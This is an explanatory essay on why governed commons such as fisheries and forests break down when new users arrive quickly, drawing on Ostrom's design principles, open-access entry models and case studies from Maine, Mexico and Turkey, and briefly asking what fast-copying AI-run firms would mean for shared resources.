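# Commons Collapse under Rapid Entry of New Users, and What It Implies for Self-Replicating Firms

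## What a governed commons is, and why new users threaten it

A commons, or common-pool resource, is a shared resource that is hard to keep people out of and where one user's take leaves less for the others. Fisheries, forests, pastures, aquifers and irrigation canals are the usual examples. A user is any person, household or firm that takes from the resource. Since the 1980s, researchers have described many communities that looked after such resources for generations under rules they made themselves. They have also reported that these arrangements often fail when conditions change quickly, such as when many new users arrive in a short time.

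*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999), a review in *Science*, defines a commons by two features. One person's use reduces what remains for others, and excluding people is costly. The first feature distinguishes a commons from a public good such as a weather forecast, which any number of people can use without depleting it. The second distinguishes it from a private good such as a car. *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the Nobel lecture of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist whose work dominates this field, treats both features as matters of degree. The cost of exclusion can also change, as it did when barbed wire made it cheap to enforce private rights on grazing land. A commons can also be man-made. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) counts mainframe computers, government treasuries and the Internet as common-pool resources, from which users take things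 such as processing time and budget allocations.

### Open access and common property

The word "commons" refers to the resource, whatever the rules for using it. Under open access, nobody has the right or the power to keep new users out. Under common property, a defined group holds the resource and may exclude others. Governments and private owners can also hold a commons. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that no single form of ownership works well for all such resources.

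The inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey illustrates the difference. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, retells the case from fieldwork by Fikret Berkes. About 100 fishers worked there, many in two- or three-person boats. In the early 1970s they raced without restraint for the best places, the main symptom of open access. The race sometimes led to violence and raised the cost of fishing. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade working out a system by trial and error. Each September the fishers list all licence holders and the usable fishing sites, which they space so that one net does not block the fish from the next. They draw lots for a starting site. Each boat moves one site east every day until January and one site west every day after that, which gives everybody an equal chance at the migrating fish.

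Enforcement takes little effort. The fisher whose turn it is at a good site will arrive early, catch any intruder in the act and can count on support from the others, who want their own turns to be safe. The fishers settled the few infractions at the local coffeehouse. Ostrom calls the result common property, meaning that a known group holds defined rights and polices them itself. But the scheme depends on some balance between boats and sites. If the September list grew much faster than the fishers could find new sites, some boats would have nowhere to go when their turn came.

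### Hardin's argument and Ostrom's reply

The modern debate began with *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all herders. A herder who adds one animal gains nearly its whole value, which Hardin set at about +1. The damage from the extra grazing falls on everyone, so the herder bears only a fraction of −1. With equal shares, that loss is 0.1 among ten herders and 0.01 among a hundred, which implies that a larger crowd strengthens the temptation to add animals. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin wrote. He saw two remedies, state control or private ownership. His later article of the same title, for Econlib's economics encyclopedia, narrowed the claim to ruin in an "unmanaged commons", which is much closer to what this literature now calls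 open access.

Ostrom replied in 1990 that some users had escaped the trap while others had not, and that the useful task was to find out why. Hardin's herders cannot talk to one another, make a binding agreement or change the rules, but real users often can. Later evidence supports her on this point. Ostrom and colleagues report a comparison of 97 farmer-owned and 21 government-owned irrigation systems in Nepal. At the tail end of the canals, where water is hardest to get, cropping intensity was 237% on the farmers' systems and 182% on the government's (100% means one full season of crops on all the land). Hardin's remedy of state control also failed in some places. Ostrom describes how governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised village forests but could not field enough foresters to guard them, which turned common property into open access. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues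 (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, call this the typical result of such takeovers. Ostrom also recognised that communities can fail to govern a commons, and her list of possible reasons included outside changes that come too fast for a group to adjust its own arrangements.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom compared institutions that had successfully managed shared resources for generations, including Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese mountain commons and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. Their rules differed a good deal, but they shared eight features, which she called design principles. The last applies only to larger systems.

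| Design principle, in plain words | Does it presuppose a stable, known set of users? |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Yes |
| 2. Fit: rules on when, where, how and how much to take suit local conditions, and those who receive more contribute more | Partly |
| 3. Participation: most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them | Yes |
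| 4. Monitoring: those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them | Yes |
| 5. Graduated penalties: a first offence costs little and repeated offences cost more | Yes |
| 6. Dispute settlement: users can resolve conflicts locally, quickly and cheaply | No |
| 7. Recognition: outside governments accept the users' right to organise | Partly |
| 8. Nesting: small groups manage local matters within larger organisations | No |

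The right-hand column is an inference from the reasons Ostrom gave; she did not sort the principles this way herself. The case is clearest for boundaries. Ostrom argued that if outsiders can enter freely, users who restrain themselves risk losing the benefit to others. Where many people could enter and demand is high, users may discount the future so heavily that only today's harvest counts. Their situation is then close to a game played once, in which each user's best move is to overuse the resource.

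Graduated penalties need stable users for a different reason. A small fine is far less than a cheat can gain, but it works because the people who impose it know the offender's circumstances, the offender's reputation suffers, and everyone learns that somebody is watching. Most users in these systems comply on condition that others do, and the penalty reassures them that they are not being taken advantage of. These effects are weaker when the offender is a stranger who may be gone next month. Monitoring like Alanya's also depends on users knowing whose turn it is, and participation requires a settled group of people to consult.

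Recognition is marked "partly" because its wording changed. The original version required only that governments not challenge the users' right to make rules. A later table, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, adds that users hold long-term rights to the resource. Fit is also mixed, because a quota or rotation that suits a certain number of users may need to be replaced if that number changes.

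In 1990 Ostrom described her list of principles as "quite speculative" and declined to call them necessary conditions, although ten years later she knew of no empirical study that had challenged their validity. She also warned that closed boundaries are not sufficient, because a limited group can still increase its catch until it destroys the stock.

### What Ostrom and her colleagues wrote about growth and migration

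The literature that made the case for self-government also contains a warning about newcomers. In their Science review, Ostrom and colleagues called "too rapid inclusion of users" the counterpoint to exclusion, and wrote that fast growth in any user group can put a resource under stress. Their example was the jet ski. Annual sales in the United States rose from about 50,000 to more than 150,000 in ten years. This growth brought conflict with other boaters, fishers and homeowners, a disproportionate rise in accidents, and disturbance to wildlife. The example shows that rapid entry can strain a shared resource, but it doesn't show that a governed one collapsed.

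The review also says that migrants often do not share the residents' understanding of how the resource works or of the rules and norms that protect it. (A norm is a shared expectation about how much one may take, which people keep up through approval, shame and small sanctions.) The residents feel threatened and may lose their reason to hold back. They may then stop enforcing their own restraint, or even join the race to use up what is left, and so cause part of the damage themselves. In a passage about global resources such as the climate, the review adds that having more participants makes it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them.

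Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, stated the threat most directly. Major migration in or out "is always a threat that may or may not be countered effectively". Newcomers may not trust the others and may be slow to learn norms that took a long time to form. She reported that some self-organised systems in areas of rapid settlement had collapsed within a fairly short time. She relied for this on a 1996 book by the economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau, and gave no count of how many systems had failed or survived. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, wrote that governance is easier when user populations, technology and economic conditions change at a moderate rate, and when users can exclude outsiders at low cost.

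Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* reviewed the evidence on group size and found no uniform effect on how well groups manage a commons. Shui Yan Tang found no statistical link between the number of users and performance among 37 farmer-run irrigation systems with between 7 and 300 users, and Wai Fung Lam found none in a larger set from Nepal, with up to 475 irrigators. In Arun Agrawal's study of forest groups, the smallest were less able to guard their forests than those of moderate size, probably in part because more members provide more labor and money for patrols. Some new settlers learn and accept the existing rules, although others frequently disrupt them. The irrigation studies are good evidence that larger groups do not necessarily perform worse, but they compare groups of different sizes rather than following a single group as it doubles, so they provide little evidence about the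 effect of how fast a group grows.

### Three conditions that often run together

Accounts of newcomers ruining a commons tend to combine three conditions, which can occur separately and do their damage in different ways.

- **Fast growth in numbers.** The entry rate is the speed at which the number of users, or their capacity to take, grows. A high rate shortens the time in which users can notice a problem and agree on a remedy. It does not require outsiders. In Canada's northern cod fishery in the 1980s, as Dietz, Ostrom and Stern recount, the government itself let the number of licensed fishers rise considerably and subsidised new vessels, on the strength of stock estimates that proved too hopeful. The fishery collapsed.
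- **Open entry.** Here the trouble is that restraint does not pay, because anyone may come and take what the present users leave. Entry can be open while few people arrive. It can also be open without the resource collapsing: catch limits protected the north Pacific halibut for decades while access was unrestricted, though the race for shares wasted money, endangered crews and lowered the quality of the fish.
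- **Newcomers without the local norms.** In this case the loss is one of trust. Conditional cooperators stop cooperating once they see enough people who do not. A few strangers a year may pick up the norms as they go, and a village that grows quickly through its own children may hardly face the problem at all.

A land rush or a new road can bring all three conditions at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them did the harm. The right remedy depends on the cause, since excluding outsiders does not stop members from buying bigger boats. Separating the conditions matters even more for predicting the effects of a new kind of user, which might bring one of them without the others.

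### Self-replicating firms

A self-replicating firm is one whose staff and management are AI, so the whole organisation can be copied as software. It could in principle double much sooner than a human firm, which must hire, train and build, though its pace would depend on the supply of computing power and capital. Each copy could count as a new user of a commons.

Copying affects the entry rate most directly, though how much depends on the resource. A copied fishing company still needs boats, whereas a copied firm that draws on shared computing time or a public budget may need almost nothing physical of its own. Whether entry is open depends on who holds the resource and whether they can refuse the copies. A copy would presumably start with the original's norms, which may or may not include a settled habit of restraint.

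Breakdown here means that the users' rules no longer hold the total take to what the resource can bear. The question is whether copying at machine speed would make breakdown close to certain or only more likely. The stronger claim holds only if speed alone can defeat a well-governed commons, even one with closed boundaries and an enforced limit on the total take, or if copying reliably brings open entry and a loss of norms. The weaker claim requires only that faster entry raises the risk in some commons while others still have defences that work.

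## When users arrive faster than rules can be made

Making a rule takes time because users have to notice that the resource is declining, agree on the cause, decide who will give up what, and find a way to enforce the agreement. The rule lag is the time from the first sign of overuse until users have agreed on a rule and begun to enforce it. At Alanya, the fishers took more than a decade to work out their rotation. A lag that long may do little harm if the number of users barely changes, but if the number grows quickly, the resource may be badly depleted before the rule exists.

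### A model of entry

Economists have a standard model of how entry affects a shared stock. In 1968 Vernon Smith's *Economics of Production from Natural Resources* (reprinted in 2000) used a single dynamic model of an industry for fish, timber, petroleum and minerals. For fisheries, economists usually combine Smith's treatment of entry with the Gordon–Schaefer model, an older description of how a stock grows while people fish it. This gives one equation for the fish and one for the boats:

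dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − qES

dE/dt = φ(pqS − c)E

S is the fish stock, and K is the largest stock the habitat can support. r is the stock's natural growth rate when fish are few. E is fishing effort, which can be thought of as the number of boats, and q is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year, so the yearly catch is qES. If each fish sells for p and each boat costs c per year, a boat earns a yearly profit of pqS − c. φ is the speed of entry. When φ is higher, more boats enter each year for a given profit, or leave for a given loss.

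The fleet stops changing when a boat just covers its costs, which happens when pqS = c. The stock at that point is S = c/(pq), and the fleet size that keeps it there is E = (r/q)(1 − S/K). Neither expression contains φ, so under open access the resting point is the same whether the boats arrive over a century or within a few seasons.

The value of φ does change the path. While fish are plentiful, every boat makes money, so boats keep arriving until the stock has fallen to c/(pq). If they arrive quickly, the fleet is by then much larger than the stock can support. Boats leave only as they lose money, and the stock keeps falling in the meantime.

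A worked example shows the size of the effect. Take a stock with K = 100 and r = 0.5 a year, and set price and cost so that the resting point is 40. The fleet begins by catching 5% of the stock each year, and at the resting point it would catch 30%. Working the two equations forward in yearly steps gives these results:

| Speed of entry and exit | Largest share of the stock caught in a year | Lowest stock | Year of lowest stock |
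|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (the fleet grows 15% in the first year) | 31% | 38 | 36 |
| Fast (the fleet grows 75% in the first year) | 59% | 20 | 9 |
| Fast entry, slow exit | 59% | 13 | 13 |

All three fisheries have the same equilibrium. If this stock could not reproduce below a level of 25, the slow fleet would never endanger it, but the fast fleet would push it below that level by year 8.

*The Rule of Capture and the Economic Dynamics of Natural Resource Use* (Johnston, 2005), a law review article, cites a proof by the economist Peter Berck that the standard model cannot produce extinction, because its stock always grows back from low numbers. A deep dip in that model costs everybody money but is temporary. A dip causes extinction only if the stock has a minimum viable level, below which deaths exceed births even when nobody is fishing.

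Fast entry does the most damage when boats also react late. If boats respond to profit continuously and leave as readily as they enter, the lowest stock in the example falls toward about 11 as φ increases, but no further. With yearly steps there is no such floor, because boats respond to last year's profit and can overshoot by any amount. In the continuous version of the model in Bjørndal and Conrad's *The Dynamics of an Open Access Fishery* (1987), the fleet and the stock always settle at the resting point. In a yearly version, they settled when the entry parameter was 0.0001 vessels per dollar of profit but circled the resting point indefinitely when it was 0.000175. In the notation above, the change comes when φc exceeds S/(K − S), with S at its resting value.

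### What slows the fall

North Sea herring came close to the dangerous case. Herring swim in schools, and a boat with electronic fish-finders can still fill its nets when few schools are left. Bjørndal and Conrad estimated from Norwegian catches between 1963 and 1977 that a 1% fall in the stock reduced the catch by only about 0.56%, so halving the stock would reduce a boat's catch by about a third. They then simulated the fishery with actual prices and costs, starting from 2.3 million tonnes. At 1975 prices and costs the resting point would have been about 430,000 tonnes, but the simulated stock fell below that level and was still falling in 1977, when Norway and the European Economic Community closed the fishery. Norwegian boats had been leaving quickly since 1968, but apparently not fast enough to stop the decline. When Bjørndal and Conrad assumed that the fishery stayed open and the price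 jumped to 2,000 kroner a tonne in 1978, from 735 in 1975, the simulated herring died out in 1983. In reality the ban lasted until 1981, and by 1983 the stock had recovered to an estimated 600,000 tonnes.

Johnston is less worried about open access, arguing that it normally produces cycles in which profits attract harvesters, the stock falls, losses drive harvesters out, and the stock recovers. Nearly a century of records for cod off Norway's Lofoten Islands shows swings of this kind, as do long records for French sardines and Canadian sockeye salmon. He argues that collapse happens when harvesters are slow to leave, and he blames much of the delay on government subsidies that keep boats fishing unprofitable stocks. The third row of the table fits his argument, because slow exit lowered the minimum stock from 20 to 13. But his cycles require that the stock can recover and that fish become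 more expensive to catch as they grow scarce. The California sardine fishery did not meet the second condition. Because sardines school, they stayed profitable to catch as the stock shrank, and the fishery collapsed in 1952.

*Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction* (Burgess, Costello and colleagues, 2014) gives a condition for this safeguard to fail. If a 1% fall in abundance raises the cost of catching each animal by β percent, and a 1% fall in supply raises its price by f percent, harvesting can stay profitable down to the last animal only if f is at least as large as β. Among published estimates for aquatic species, the median f was 0.22 and the median β was 0.56, so in a typical case costs rise faster than prices and people stop before the last animal is caught. Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna are exceptions because their range shrinks even faster than their numbers, which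 keeps the remaining fish densely packed and cheap to find. Even when costs rise faster than prices, a stock that can't sustain itself below some minimum size could be lost well before harvesting becomes unprofitable.

Fast adjustment can even help a harvested population survive. Holden and McDonald-Madden (2017), in *High prices for rare species can drive large populations extinct*, modelled animals whose price rises as they become rare. In their model, survival depended on the initial harvesting effort as well as the size of the population, so even a large population could go extinct. When harvesters adjusted their effort quickly, the population survived a wider range of initial efforts, presumably because people who react quickly to losses also leave quickly. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that speed is harmful. The danger comes from quick entry combined with slow exit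 and a resource that cannot recover from a steep decline.

### The doubling race

The model has no rules in it. A simple count of users, leaving out the economics, can help show whether a community could make one in time. Suppose a commons has 10 users and can support 80. The number of users must double three times to reach 80, and how long that takes depends only on the growth rate.

| Growth in the number of users | Time for one doubling | Time from 10 to 80 users | Extra time if the resource were ten times larger | Growth during a ten-year rule lag |
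|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 105 years | 116 years | 1.2-fold |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 3 years | 3.3 years | 1,024-fold |
| Doubling every week | 1 week | 3 weeks | 23 days | Beyond any physical limit |

A lag like Alanya's is well within the time shown in the first row. A community growing at 2% a year could argue about rules for ten years and have only about a fifth more users at the end. If the number of users doubled every year, the community would have passed the limit seven years before the argument ended.

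The margin is smaller than the third column implies, because the rule lag starts at the first sign of overuse, not when the first newcomer arrives. If users notice the strain only when the commons is half full, they have one doubling left before it is full, which takes 35 years in the slow case and a week in the fastest.

A larger resource helps little when users multiply quickly. Ten times the capacity leaves room for 3.3 more doublings in the number of users, whatever the growth rate. Those doublings take more than a century at 2% a year, which is ample time to build an institution, but only about three weeks if users double weekly. Shortening the rule lag also helps little, since a community that agreed on rules in one year instead of ten would still face 52 weekly doublings.

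These figures describe the fastest case, in which nothing slows the newcomers. In practice, newcomers would start to lose money as the resource thinned, and they would run short of boats, capital or (for a firm made of software) computing power. The figures also assume that nobody has acted beforehand. If a limit on the total take is already in force, no new agreement is needed, and the permitted take stays the same when the number of users doubles. Enforcement still becomes harder, because somebody must watch 80 users instead of 10, and each user has a smaller share to protect.

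### Sea urchins in Maine

The timeline of Maine's sea urchin boom shows how users can arrive faster than rules can be made. Japanese diners prize the urchin's roe, and after Japan's own stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, its importers looked further and further away for supplies. In *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*, Johnson, Wilson and colleagues traced what happened when those buyers reached Maine in 1987. The state had recorded no urchin landings in the previous two years. Urchins covered the shallow sea floor, so anyone who could dive could fill a boat. They were probably so abundant because fishing had removed most of the cod and other groundfish that ate them.

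Landings were 1.4 million pounds in 1987 and peaked at around 42 million pounds in 1993. That is a thirtyfold rise in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. The state made its first rule, a special permit, in 1992. In 1993 it added a minimum size, a closed season in summer and limits on the size of drag gear. By 1994 nearly 3,000 licensed divers and draggers were at work, and the state stopped issuing new licences and split the coast into two zones. In 1996 it set up a form of co-management, in which a council of about 15 people from the industry and two independent scientists advised the state. (A later article by some of the same researchers dates this step to 1994.)

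None of it stopped the decline. Landings fell from 25.8 million pounds in 1996 to an average of 8.2 million a year between 2000 and 2004. By 2009 they had fallen to 1.45 million pounds, almost exactly their starting level, and 411 people were still fishing.

The rules seem to have come late. At the boom's average pace, landings had time to double about four times between the buyers' arrival and the first permit. The moratorium on licences came a year after the peak, so it froze the fleet at close to its largest size. But Maine had no urchin rules in 1987, so the case shows newcomers using up a resource before anyone governed it, rather than breaking a working institution. Late rules also cannot by themselves explain why the decline continued for the fifteen years from 1994 to 2009, when entry was closed.

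### Ledges and lobsters

Johnson and colleagues give a different explanation: the state made its rules on the wrong spatial scale. They interviewed four urchin fishers, a buyer and two government scientists, a small group with long knowledge of the fishery. Divers told them that urchins gather at the top of each underwater ledge, where the kelp grows. When a diver removes them, hungry urchins from deeper water climb up to feed, and within a month or two their roe is good enough to sell. A diver who took only the best urchins and came back later could harvest the same ledge again and again.

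But no diver could count on finding them there later. The zones were at least 100 miles long, a ledge could measure less than a hundred metres, and any licence holder could work any ledge in the zone. Whatever one diver left, another was likely to take. "If you know where it is, you take it," one of them said. Limits on licences and fishing days reduced the total pressure a little but did not change this incentive, so each ledge remained under open access even after the fishery had closed to new entrants.

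Overfishing a ledge could also change it for good. Once the urchins were gone, thick kelp grew and sheltered crabs, which ate young urchins as they settled. The divers knew of no ledge that had recovered from this state. This effect is close to the minimum viable level in the model, and it makes speed more important than the scale argument alone would. If depleted ledges had recovered within a few years, the state could have learned from its mistakes and tried smaller zones. Because they did not, the boom of 1987 to 1993 used up much of the time in which better rules could have worked. I think speed and scale together explain the collapse better than either does alone, though nobody has settled the question by making a comparison with a fishery that had ledge-sized rights and an equally fast boom.

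Atlantic Canada came closest to trying the first half of that by giving leaseholders exclusive areas. The results were mixed at best, although disease and the distance to buyers may have been the cause.

The same coastal communities also run a lobster fishery that is one of the best-known successes in commons management. *The cost of useful knowledge and collective action in three fisheries* (Wilson, Acheson and Johnson, 2013) compares it with the urchin fishery, where many of the same people work. To fish for lobster, a newcomer must first be accepted by the "harbor gang", the group that works out of one harbor and defends a territory of about 100 square miles. Members sometimes destroy an intruder's traps. They know one another, can see where everyone's traps are, and will be fishing the same water next year.

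Their formal rules took about 120 years to accumulate. Fishers may use only traps, must return lobsters that are too small or too large, and may not sell females carrying eggs. Traps need an escape panel that rots away if the trap is lost. In 1995 the state legislature let fishers in each of seven zones change some of the rules by a two-thirds vote. No rule caps the total catch, yet some 6,000 boats landed 123 million pounds in 2012, about six times the average between 1947 and 1989. Wilson and colleagues credit the rules in part, along with favourable water temperatures and a shortage of the fish that eat lobsters.

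The comparison rules out the explanation that the urchin fishery collapsed because Maine's fishers did not know how to cooperate. Fleet size doesn't explain the collapse either, since there are now about twice as many lobster boats as there were urchin licences at the peak. The lobster fishers had small territories with guarded entry, and they had time. Around 1930, their catches fell to between 5 and 7 million pounds, prices fell too, and 40% of them went out of business within two years. Wilson and colleagues describe this as the experience that turned the industry towards conservation. The fishers had a second chance because the lobsters were still there after they had learned from the crash. The two fisheries differ in both pace and spatial scale, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

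### Buyers who move on

Maine's urchin fishery was part of a wider sequence. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006), in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, compiled urchin harvests from around the world and found that they rose and fell in one region after another. The sequence began in Japan and moved to Korea, then along the Pacific coast of North America and to Chile, and later to Russia and the northwest Atlantic. Within Maine, harvests rose and fell county by county from west to east, and much faster, because buyers already had their contacts and needed little new equipment.

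Berkes and colleagues called the harvesters and buyers behind such sequences roving bandits, a term from the economist Mancur Olson. A roving bandit depletes one place and moves to the next, so it has no stake in the future of either. Robert Steneck, a coauthor of the paper, said in the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*, "Maine was just a small island in the way." The fishers were often local, but the demand moved from coast to coast, and it could reach a new coast much sooner than the people there could learn how much harvesting their urchins could withstand.

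Berkes and colleagues argue mainly that such exploitation can deplete stocks faster than regulators can respond. For small, local stocks, they write, "the resource may vanish even before the problem is noted" (excerpted in the blog post *Marine resources and property rights*, 2006). The rule lag would then never begin, because nobody would see a first sign of overuse in time. They concluded that restraining institutions must be in place before the resource is at risk. This is hard to achieve, since few communities will spend effort on rules for something nobody yet wants to buy.

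*Rapid Global Expansion of Invertebrate Fisheries* (Anderson, Flemming and colleagues, 2011) found a similar pattern in broader catch records, which covered shellfish, squid, urchins and similar animals from 1950 to 2004. The time from a fishery's start to its first peak shortened by about six years between the 1950s and the 1990s, with a margin of error of three years. Sea cucumber fisheries peaked later the further they were from Hong Kong, the main market, as we would expect if buyers were roving. Anderson and colleagues thought it unlikely that research and management could keep up.

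Their evidence on what caused the declines is weaker. They worked from catches, which can fall because the stock has shrunk, the market has changed or a government has restricted fishing. They estimate that 34% of these fisheries were over-exploited, collapsed or closed by 2004, but that figure includes some under strict management. The shortening time to peak is therefore better evidence that exploitation has sped up than that it usually depletes the stock.

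### Does scarcity produce its own rules?

A serious counterargument comes from the economists Yujiro Hayami and Masao Kikuchi, who proposed in 1981 that pressure on a resource leads people to create institutions. Nobody needs rules for sharing land or water while it is abundant, but as it becomes scarce, people begin to compete for it and have more to gain from defining and enforcing rights. On this view, more users should eventually lead to better governance.

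Hayami and Kikuchi's main evidence was a comparison of villages in Asia. Japanese villages had long been densely populated and relied for irrigation on small mountain streams that neighbours had to share. They developed tight rules and strong local organisations. Villages in Thailand, Malaysia and most of the Philippines had plenty of land until at least the middle of the nineteenth century and were more loosely organised. The Ilocos region of the Philippines, which is mountainous and crowded, had well-run irrigation groups like Japan's. Hayami and Kikuchi also suggested a selection mechanism, in which villages that failed to organise their water would give way to more cooperative ones.

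Baland and Platteau answered them in *Other recent changes on the rural scene*, a section of their 1996 book that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization hosts online. They accept that scarcity can lead to tighter rules, but point out that the argument assumes slow population growth. Hayami and Kikuchi themselves wrote that village norms take "a very long time, often several generations" to change. If users multiply quickly, the resource may be gone before people recognise the problem or learn to act together.

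Even Japan fits this reply. Its villagers learned to manage their forests only after traumatic deforestation, and they succeeded because they acted before the damage became irreversible. Maine's lobster fishers were lucky in much the same way. In both places people learned restraint from scarcity, but only because the resource survived long enough for them to change how they used it.

Baland and Platteau raise another objection, which would hold even if growth were slow. Rules that suit today's users may not last if the number of users keeps rising. Once each share is too small to live on, people with no other income will break the rules to survive. Japanese villages limited population growth as well as forest use. Limiting use alone gains time without removing the pressure from a growing population.

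Neither side says how fast is too fast, but doubling times give a rough idea. If norms take three generations, or about 75 years, to change, a population growing at 2% a year will more than quadruple in that time. That could already be too much for a crowded forest, although 2% growth is slow enough for a formal rule that takes ten years to negotiate. Hayami and Kikuchi's process can therefore work at the pace of ordinary population growth if the resource has some slack or formal rules arrive before the norms change. If users doubled every year, as urchin landings in Maine nearly did, the process would need rules written before the scarcity began.

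## When a community cannot keep outsiders out

A community with good rules can still lose its resource if it cannot keep outsiders out. Its restraint can even attract them, because the stock grows when members take less, and outsiders will travel farther for a richer stock.

The entry model in the previous section helps to explain why outsiders come. In its worked example, a local boat breaks even when the stock is at 40% of its maximum. A boat from elsewhere must also pay for the trip, and if that raises its costs by half, it breaks even at 60%. Outsiders then have no reason to visit a community that keeps its stock at 50%, but they will visit one that rebuilds its stock to 70%. Distance therefore protects a poor fishing ground better than a rich one. It also protects less when grounds elsewhere run out, because a crew with nothing to catch at home gives up little by travelling.

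A similar calculation shows when members stop holding back. Suppose a scallop would sell for 10 pesos today and 15 pesos next year. Leaving it on the reef pays only if the chance that an outsider takes it first is below one in three. Members will not all reach that point at the same time, and those who harvest early raise the risk of loss for the rest. A few outsiders could therefore trigger a much larger harvest by the members.

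### Puerto Peñasco

Maine's urchin boom began before the fishery had any rules, but outsiders came to Puerto Peñasco, a fishing and tourist town on Mexico's Gulf of California, when its rules were already working. In *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009) followed a cooperative of 22 commercial divers there who harvested rock scallops and black murex snails. In 2002, without waiting for government approval, the divers closed about 30% of their fishing grounds, creating one reserve around San Jorge Island and two near the coast. A local conservation group and the University of Arizona helped them count the shellfish. Cudney-Bueno led the counts and helped run the divers' meetings.

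The divers enforced their rules mostly through shame. If somebody cheated, a member would often raise it at a meeting without naming the culprit, who would assume that at least one other person knew. This also protected the informer, since the divers thought as badly of accusers as of cheats. They held 15 meetings in two years, and at least 80% of the members attended each.

The local divers also dealt with outsiders informally. When a local buyer brought in cheaper divers from another region, the locals advised them to fish where the currents were strong and the water was murky, and the newcomers soon left. The navy and the local fisheries office helped patrol the island three times. The reserves had no legal status, and the officials helped because they and the divers knew one another.

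For two years the system worked well. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto confirmed only 13 cases of poaching in at least 2,000 fishing trips. Around the island, scallops and snails reached densities of up to 160 per 100 square metres, higher than anyone had reported elsewhere in the Gulf. The grounds that stayed open benefited too. Young scallops there became about 21% more common, young snails became more than three times as common, and the average scallop in the divers' catch was 20% heavier. In interviews, more than 85% of the divers said the reserves had benefited them.

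News of the recovery spread along the coast. In 2004 divers from more than 300 km away, eight hours by boat, began to fish at the island. At about the same time the head of the local fisheries office, who was from the town, was replaced, and the local divers lost their official support. They confronted the outsiders at least three times. They considered using force but decided against it, because they had no legal right to expel anyone and could have been prosecuted.

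The rules then failed in a definite order:

1. The outsiders fished the island reserve.
2. The local divers who had traditionally worked there joined in, to get a share before the outsiders took everything. Within a month the island's mollusc populations had halved.
3. The divers who worked closer to shore began to fish the coastal reserves, although no outsiders had gone there. They could see their colleagues bringing in large catches, and they expected the extra supply to push prices down.

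In less than two months, every member of the cooperative had fished in a reserve at least once. Before the outsiders came, fewer than 10% had ever done so.

This order of events counts against the idea that local discipline was already failing. It also shows that the damage spread beyond what the outsiders took. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto do not say how many outsiders came, but the institution could fail without the number of users multiplying, because the members themselves stripped the coastal reserves. Their close ties had made shame effective, but now discouraged them from confronting each other. Nobody wanted to accuse a friend or relative of something that everybody had done, and some leading members stayed away from meetings to avoid particular people. Only one of the next six meetings had a quorum.

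In 2006 the Mexican government granted the cooperative exclusive rights to fish for rock scallops in its old grounds, provided it followed an approved plan with catch limits. The divers resumed their counts, and meetings had full attendance again. This revival supports Cudney-Bueno and Basurto's view that the missing legal right was crucial. Still, they could not separate the effect of the missing right from the effects of the outsiders' arrival or the change of official, and they reported a recovery in cooperation rather than in the scallop stock.

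### The Seri and Kino Bay

Further south on the same gulf, two neighbouring communities have fished for similar species under different rights. Kino Bay is a town of about 5,000 people. The Seri, an indigenous people of about 600, live in two villages, and Punta Chueca is the one closer to Kino Bay. Divers in both communities gather pen shells, a large shellfish with a valuable muscle, while breathing through a hose from a compressor on the boat. Until 1975 both communities fished under the same national permits, and both depleted one species after another.

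In 1975 the government gave the Seri exclusive rights to the waters around Tiburón Island, but for about ten years outside buyers still controlled the trade and overfishing continued. Then fish grew scarce, and more boats from Kino Bay wanted to enter the Infiernillo Channel, the narrow strait between the island and the mainland. Between 1984 and 1987 the Seri began to charge for entry. They also required each outside boat to hire a Seri crew member, who received an equal share of the earnings and could watch what the others did. An armed group of villagers, the Traditional Guard, patrolled the area.

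The fishers of Kino Bay had no such control. Permits there belonged mainly to fish buyers who did not fish, and the law set no limit on how many permits a buyer could hold or how many boats could work under them. Some buyers brought in boats from elsewhere to increase their trade. Local fishers objected but usually could not stop them.

Diving surveys suggest that pen shells were much denser at Seri sites than at Kino Bay sites. In 2001 researchers counted an average of 64 per 300 square metres at five Seri sites. In 2004 other researchers found fewer than five in the same area at most of the Kino Bay sites. The surveys took place in different years, but catch rates in 2007 were also higher in the channel, where divers brought up 2 kg of meat an hour, compared with 1.1 kg at an important Kino Bay ground.

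The two communities differed in more than the Seri's legal right. The channel is only 5 to 15 metres deep and narrow enough for villagers to see boats coming and going, whereas Kino Bay is wide and open. Eelgrass covers part of the channel for some of the year and makes the shells there hard to collect. The Seri also had a long history of defending their territory against outsiders, which gave them a reason to act together. They let some outsiders into the channel but decided who could enter and on what terms, which was enough to keep the number of boats down and give the village a share of the profit.

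### Alanya, Bodrum and Izmir

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey rotated their boats among fishing sites, while larger groups at Bodrum and in the Bay of Izmir failed to organise. Alanya had about 100 fishers and 45 small boats when Berkes studied it between 1976 and 1978 (*Local Level Management and the Commons Problem*, 1986). Ostrom, citing Berkes, reports about 400 fishers at Bodrum and 1,800 in the Bay of Izmir in 1983.

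Bodrum's inshore fishery did well until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some fishers to build trawlers, and it rarely enforced the law that required trawlers to stay at least three miles from shore. The first trawlers made money, which attracted more boats, until the whole fleet spent more on fishing than it earned. A tourist boom added charter boats and part-time fishers. The local cooperative tried to settle the quarrels among them, but it no longer existed by 1983.

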